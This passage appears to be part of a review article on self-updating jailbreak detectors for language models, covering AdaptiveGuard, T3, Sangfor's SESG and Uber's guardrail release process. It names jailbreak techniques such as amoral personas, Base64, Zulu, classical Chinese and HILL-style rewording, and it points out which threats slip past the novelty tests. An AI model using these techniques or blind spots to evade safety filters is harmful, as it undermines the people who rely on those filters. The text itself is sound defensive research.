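where *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub> are the model's raw scores for "safe" and "unsafe", and *T* is a temperature. The energy is low when at least one label has a high score. At a temperature of 1, scores of 5 and 0 give an energy of −5.0, and scores of 0.5 and 0 give −1.0. The loss is

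*L*<sub>novel</sub> = mean<sub>ordinary</sub> max(0, *E*(*x*) − *m*<sub>in</sub>)² + mean<sub>jailbreak</sub> max(0, *m*<sub>out</sub> − *E*(*x*))².

The loss pushes the energy of ordinary prompts below *m*<sub>in</sub> and the energy of about 17,000 known jailbreaks above *m*<sub>out</sub>. Training minimizes the average of this loss and cross-entropy.

Once deployed, AdaptiveGuard measures a prompt's novelty by Mahalanobis distance, which worked better than energy for this purpose. It computes the prompt's distance from the average safe prompt and from the average unsafe one, and takes the smaller. If that distance exceeds the 99th percentile of the training prompts' distances, the detector treats the prompt as a new attack and updates itself.

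In a set of 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts, the novelty test flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. This was easier than finding an unknown attack, because the model had already trained on thousands of jailbreaks, some of which may resemble the test attacks. Many jailbreak templates are also far longer than 100 characters, so length alone could have made them look unusual.

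The novelty test also flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, that rate would produce about 350 false alarms for every attack.

The updates use LoRA, so the original weights stay fixed. In the main experiment, AdaptiveGuard received jailbreaks of a single type one at a time and was updated after each. Its detection rate on 50 other jailbreaks of that type peaked after a median of two updates, at 100% for most types. Llama Guard needed a median of four. AdaptiveGuard needed only two examples for templates such as AIM, which assigns the chatbot an amoral persona. It needed more for Base64 and Zulu prompts, which share little text with one another.

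Learning an attack type from two examples is impressive, but the researchers updated the detector only with jailbreaks that the novelty test had correctly found, so none of the test's false alarms entered the training data. Unless a person confirmed each prompt, a deployed system would also learn from harmless text that looked odd. The updates included no harmless prompts in the attacks' format either, and a detector that flagged everything in Base64 would catch all 50 test attacks.

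The researchers measured F1 on the ordinary prompts to check whether the updates had damaged older abilities. AdaptiveGuard's median after the updates was 85%, compared with 80% for the larger version of Llama Guard. However, 640 of the 954 prompts were unsafe, so a detector that flagged every prompt would also score 80%. AdaptiveGuard therefore beat both Llama Guard and this baseline by about five points. AdaptiveGuard had also trained on prompts from the same collection as the test prompts.

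### When a new threat looks ordinary

AdaptiveGuard did much worse on one of the six threats in Sangfor's tests, false claims about which country a place belongs to. One example is a question about whether hot pot restaurants in Chongqing should have switched to Korean chilli paste now that the city is a South Korean municipality. Such texts use no attack technique, but they break the content rules that Sangfor's customers must follow. AdaptiveGuard's F1 on this threat was 18.80 out of 100, whereas flagging everything would have scored about 69.

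Ming and colleagues report that the novelty test flagged none of these texts, which read like everyday questions, so AdaptiveGuard made no update. The same happened with dangerous safety advice, on which its F1 was 70.05. On the other four threats, the novelty test flagged 20% to 60% of the training texts. Ming and colleagues then let AdaptiveGuard learn from all the texts, and its F1 was between 86 and 95. The score of 18.80 therefore reflects the novelty test's failure to flag the threat, and isn't evidence that small LoRA updates couldn't have taught the detector to recognize it.

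A novelty test can detect some threats that are worded in ordinary language. Requests for gambling advice, for example, are plainly worded and triggered updates. Whether a prompt counts as unusual depends on the encoder and on the texts used for comparison.

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, rely on novelty even more heavily. Their detector, T3, learns only what acceptable prompts look like, from about 40,000 written instructions, and flags anything that departs from them. It embeds each prompt with three sentence encoders and takes four measurements with each:

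- whether the prompt lies close to any known safe prompt, where "close" means within the distance to that safe prompt's *k*-th nearest safe neighbour;
- how many safe prompts it is close to in this sense;
- whether any safe prompt lies within the distance from the new prompt to its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts under test;
- what share of the safe prompts lies within that distance.

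T3 then fits a statistical model to these twelve numbers for safe prompts and flags any prompt whose numbers are improbable under that model. For each dataset, the table gives the results of the better of T3's two versions. The last column is the share of ordinary prompts that T3 flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the harmful texts.

| Harmful texts | AUC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
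| OffensEval (offensive social-media posts) | 0.99 | 2% |
| AdvBench (plain harmful requests) | 0.97 | 16% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.86 | 45% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.81 | 59% |
| XSTest (requests that test the line between safe and unsafe) | 0.68 | 81% |

T3 had much lower false-positive rates than most specialized detectors on the social-media posts, but its rates on the last three datasets are far too high for a detector that blocks prompts. The good results may also be partly due to a difference in source, because the harmless texts were instructions written for chatbots, and an offensive tweet is unlike such an instruction even without the insult. When Ganguly and colleagues took acceptable and unacceptable texts from a single collection of chatbot answers, T3 did no better than chance. They attribute this to profanity in the acceptable answers, which made the two groups nearly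 identical, but the lack of a difference in source could also explain it.

T3 did detect one attack that imitates ordinary text, with an AUC of 0.98 and a false-positive rate of 4.4%. That attack, HILL, rewrites harmful requests as students' questions.

Two of T3's four measurements also depend on which other prompts are being tested. In a benchmark, an attack's nearest neighbours are often other attacks, but in real traffic nearly all of them would be harmless. This could change the measurements considerably, so the benchmark results may not hold for traffic in which attacks are rare.

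### From 30 examples to a new detector in a day

Sangfor's system, SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), keeps a person between the novelty signal and the update. Besides the techniques that staff collect, it looks for unfamiliar topics in customers' traffic. The novelty score of a text *x* is its average cosine distance to the ten most similar training texts,

*s*(*x*) = (1/10) Σ<sub>*x*′</sub> (1 − cos(*φ*(*x*), *φ*(*x*′))),

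where *φ* is a general-purpose text encoder. The system keeps texts that score above the 99th percentile of the training texts' own scores. By design, about one text in 100 would exceed this even if nothing new were happening. SESG therefore groups the texts into clusters and shows staff only clusters with at least 30 members. They decide whether a cluster is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what people ask about, or noise.

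This filter is stronger than AdaptiveGuard's, but it would miss an attack used only 20 times. Ming and colleagues say that customers report most unfamiliar topics, but don't say how many the novelty score has found.

After staff confirm a threat, they supply a description and at least 30 examples. Language models expand these into about 4,000 records, half harmful and half harmless. For a new technique, the models first work out rewriting rules, such as replacing blunt words with literary allusions. They then apply the rules to plain requests covering ten kinds of harm, drawn from a pool of more than 100,000. For a new topic, the models imitate the examples and write harmless texts on the same subject for contrast. Automatic checks send malformed or mislabelled records back for correction.

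SESG then selects records according to what the current detector gets wrong. The detector classifies each record eight times with some randomness. A record counts as hard if any of the eight verdicts is wrong or if the average confidence is 0.8 or less, and SESG keeps all the hard records. It also keeps some easy ones, up to half the number of hard records for the label the detector handles better and up to a quarter for the other label. On gambling, for instance, the old detector's errors were mostly harmful texts it missed, so the hard records are mainly harmful. The extra easy harmless records keep the new detector from flagging too many harmless texts.

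Ming and colleagues compared this selection with three alternatives:

| Records kept | Gambling: records | Gambling: F1 | Role-play: records | Role-play: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,000 | 97.3 | 4,000 | 98.5 |
| Hard ones only | 2,080 | 90.1 | 1,674 | 89.4 |
| Hard ones, plus more easy ones from the label handled worse | 2,980 | 94.0 | 2,368 | 97.3 |
| Hard ones, plus more easy ones from the label handled better | 2,740 | 98.6 | 2,235 | 98.4 |

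Training only on hard records lowered scores by eight to nine points. The chosen selection did about as well as training on all the records, and its 1.3-point lead on gambling amounts to nine fewer errors on 756 texts. Its benefit is a smaller training set, which matters because SESG keeps the selected records for every later round.

Each round trains a new detector from the base model, Qwen3-1.7B, and the next step depends on its F1 score. If F1 on the new threat is below 90, the system goes back to generate more data. If it is at least 95, and F1 on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than five points, the detector can be released. Otherwise, the detector goes through a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts and penalizes missed attacks more than false alarms. Two of the six published rounds needed this stage.

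A round takes 16 hours, or 24 with reinforcement learning, and about two of those hours are human work. Sangfor's staff previously needed 40 to 90 hours per threat. Between April and June 2026, SESG dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without further help. The other was an attack in a language with little training data. The language models wrote poor examples in that language, and the staff took over after two failed rounds.

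The largest gain was on false territorial claims, where F1 rose from 21.56 to 98.98. F1 rose from 72.7 to 96.7 on classical Chinese, which is an actual attack technique. Ming and colleagues also tested the final detector on three published attacks that they had reproduced separately. These test sets contain no harmless texts, so precision is always 1 and the miss rate can be calculated as 1 − *F*1/(2 − *F*1), with F1 as a fraction.

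| Reproduced attack | Miss rate before the six rounds | Miss rate after |
|---|---|---|
| CC-BOS (classical Chinese) | 40% | 11% |
| DeepInception (role-play) | 30% | 6% |
| LogicBreak (mathematical symbols) | 44% | 14% |

The gains therefore extend beyond Sangfor's own traffic, but the new detector still misses a fair number of these attacks. Three other base models improved by similar amounts on the six threats.

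Sangfor sells this guardrail, and some of the paper's authors work there. They chose which six of the 15 threats to present. They have released all nine test sets, so other researchers can check the scores, but there is only the company's word for the count of 14 out of 15 and the time savings. The paper shows that 30 examples are enough for the whole system. It includes no detector trained on the 30 examples alone and no test with fewer than 30, so it doesn't show how much each step contributes or whether five examples would be enough.

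### Keeping the older attack types

Every update risks making the detector forget attacks it already catches. Replay reduces this risk by storing some older examples and mixing them into later training. It can protect only the attack types represented in the stored sample, so the sample needs reserved places for rare attacks. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) describes the underlying trade-off in network security, where preserving too much earlier learning makes a detector too rigid to learn new attacks and preserving too little makes it forget old ones. Adding new parameters for each attack is another option, but it is hard to use when the detector must respond quickly.

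AdaptiveGuard instead uses LoRA to limit how much an update can change the model. With full fine-tuning, the model still learned the new attacks, but its median F1 on ordinary prompts was 80.0%, compared with 85.2% with LoRA. A detector that flags everything scores 80%, so the fully fine-tuned version may have been flagging nearly everything. That would be an extreme case of forgetting caused by training on attacks alone, and including a few harmless examples in each update might have prevented it.

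The developers also updated one model on all ten attack types, one after another. They tested it on each type just after it had learned that type, and it caught every test attack. This shows that the model could keep learning new types, but not whether it still recognized the first type after the tenth.

SESG retrains from the base model on the records it has kept from every round. This remedy takes the most computation but has the best evidence. In the five rounds after the detector learned to recognize attacks in classical Chinese, its F1 on them stayed between 95.2 and 96.7, and its scores on six general safety benchmarks barely changed. Retraining from the base model also makes a bad round easy to undo, because the next version inherits none of its weights. However, each retraining takes more computation as records accumulate. Weekly self-training has the same problem. Piet and colleagues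 note that their training set grows steadily and could become too expensive to use over several years.

SESG's release rule could let small losses build up over several updates, though these results don't show it. The rule compares each new detector with the previous one and allows a loss of up to five points. A detector could lose four points on role-play in each of five rounds, 20 points in total, and pass every time. Comparing each version with a fixed minimum score would prevent this.

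### Releasing the update

Uber uses such a minimum for the guardrails on its customer-service agents. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tests and releases changes. The guardrail is a language model that reads lists of permitted and forbidden requests, so an update changes the lists rather than the model's weights. The same testing and release procedure would work for a retrained detector.

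A proposed update has to reach a minimum score on each of three collections of examples. One contains clear-cut cases that every version must get right, another contains attacks and difficult borderline cases, and the third comes from recent traffic. Examples that prompted the update can't also be used to test it. Near-duplicates and variants from the same attack campaign have to stay together, either with the examples that prompted the update or with the test examples.

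Labelling the recent traffic is harder because nobody knows in advance which prompts the guardrail got wrong. Uber has a stronger language model judge the prompts without access to the guardrail's decisions. People then review the cases where the two disagree and a sample of those where they agree, because an attack that both models missed would otherwise never reach a reviewer.

After human approval, the new version runs in shadow mode, where it classifies real traffic but blocks nothing. Staff compare its decisions with those of the current version. If one prompt in 10,000 is malicious, a trial on 100,000 prompts will include only about ten attacks, so shadow mode mainly tests for false alarms, and the miss rate has to be measured on the prepared collections. A version that passes handles a limited share of traffic before full release. If it causes problems there, Uber stops the rollout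 and keeps or restores the previous version.
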